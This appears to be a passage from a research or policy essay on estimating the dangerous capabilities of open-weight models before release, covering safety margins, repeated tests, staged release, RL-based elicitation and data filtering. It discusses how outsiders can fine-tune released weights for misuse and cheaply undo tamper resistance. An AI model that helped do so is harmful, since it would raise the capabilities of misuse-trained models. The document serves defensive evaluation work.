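A safety margin is easy to apply, but its size is hard to choose. In the evidence so far, outsiders' gains from later training range from a few points, as with INTELLECT-3 on most benchmarks, to the rise from 0% to 100% on the invented programming language. A margin wide enough for the second case would rule out every release. The margin should therefore depend on why the model fails. It should be wider if the model can already do most steps of a dangerous task than if the model lacks essential knowledge.

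A fixed number of points is also a poor margin for long tasks. In the earlier 30-step example, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the rate for the whole task from about 4% to about 21%. A developer who added ten points to the 4% would have set the ceiling at 14%, well below 21%. If the steps are roughly independent, the developer could avoid this mistake by applying the margin to each step and then calculating the rate for the whole task.

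Repeated tests directly address improvements in methods, and they work best while the developer controls the model. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change in the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or mode of release. A developer can follow this recommendation for its own changes. But once people have downloaded the weights, no one can centrally observe how they use or adapt them, so the developer won't see most changes made by outsiders.

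Testing published weights again can still be useful. A bad result can prompt hosting sites to remove dangerous variants, software companies to fix flaws faster and DNA suppliers to check orders more carefully. It can also lead the developer to withhold its next model. These measures reduce the harm a dangerous model might do, but they don't make the model less capable. Anyone with enough computing power can run the test, so governments and universities could share the cost.

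A staged release delays publishing the model's weights, which can't be undone. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, and then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service. The company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The EU Code also lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safety measure.

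The most informative release stage for estimating a ceiling on later RL would let outsiders train the model on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues mention fine-tuning services as one such stage. They note that a developer would typically not want to restrict the training data, because the purpose is to see realistic misuse before releasing the weights. The developer could track how far scores rise and close the service if they rose too far. To test the effect of RL, the service would have to let users supply their own tasks and verifiers. Even then, an attacker could wait for the weights, so the developer would learn more from paid testers and ordinary users than from the people it worries about most.

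The delay keeps the weights from legitimate users. Some safety research needs direct access to them, and hospitals or companies with sensitive data may be unable to use a model on someone else's servers. A longer delay lets testers try more methods, but not those that appear after the weights are public.

Including RL in the test gives the developer a result that sampling and imitation can't. Besides computing, RL needs practice tasks and a reliable way to mark answers, and in biology the tasks and marking may cost more than the chips. It also produces a model trained for misuse, which the developer must protect from theft. The test has to happen before release to affect the release decision. The developer would still need a safety margin, but could base it on a trained model's results instead of guessing at the whole effect of training.

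Some protections stay in the weights after release. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data can make a model harder to train for misuse, because an outsider has to supply the missing knowledge. Tse and colleagues consider this among the most durable defences, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or it finds with a search tool. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker may be able to run them in minutes for tens of dollars.
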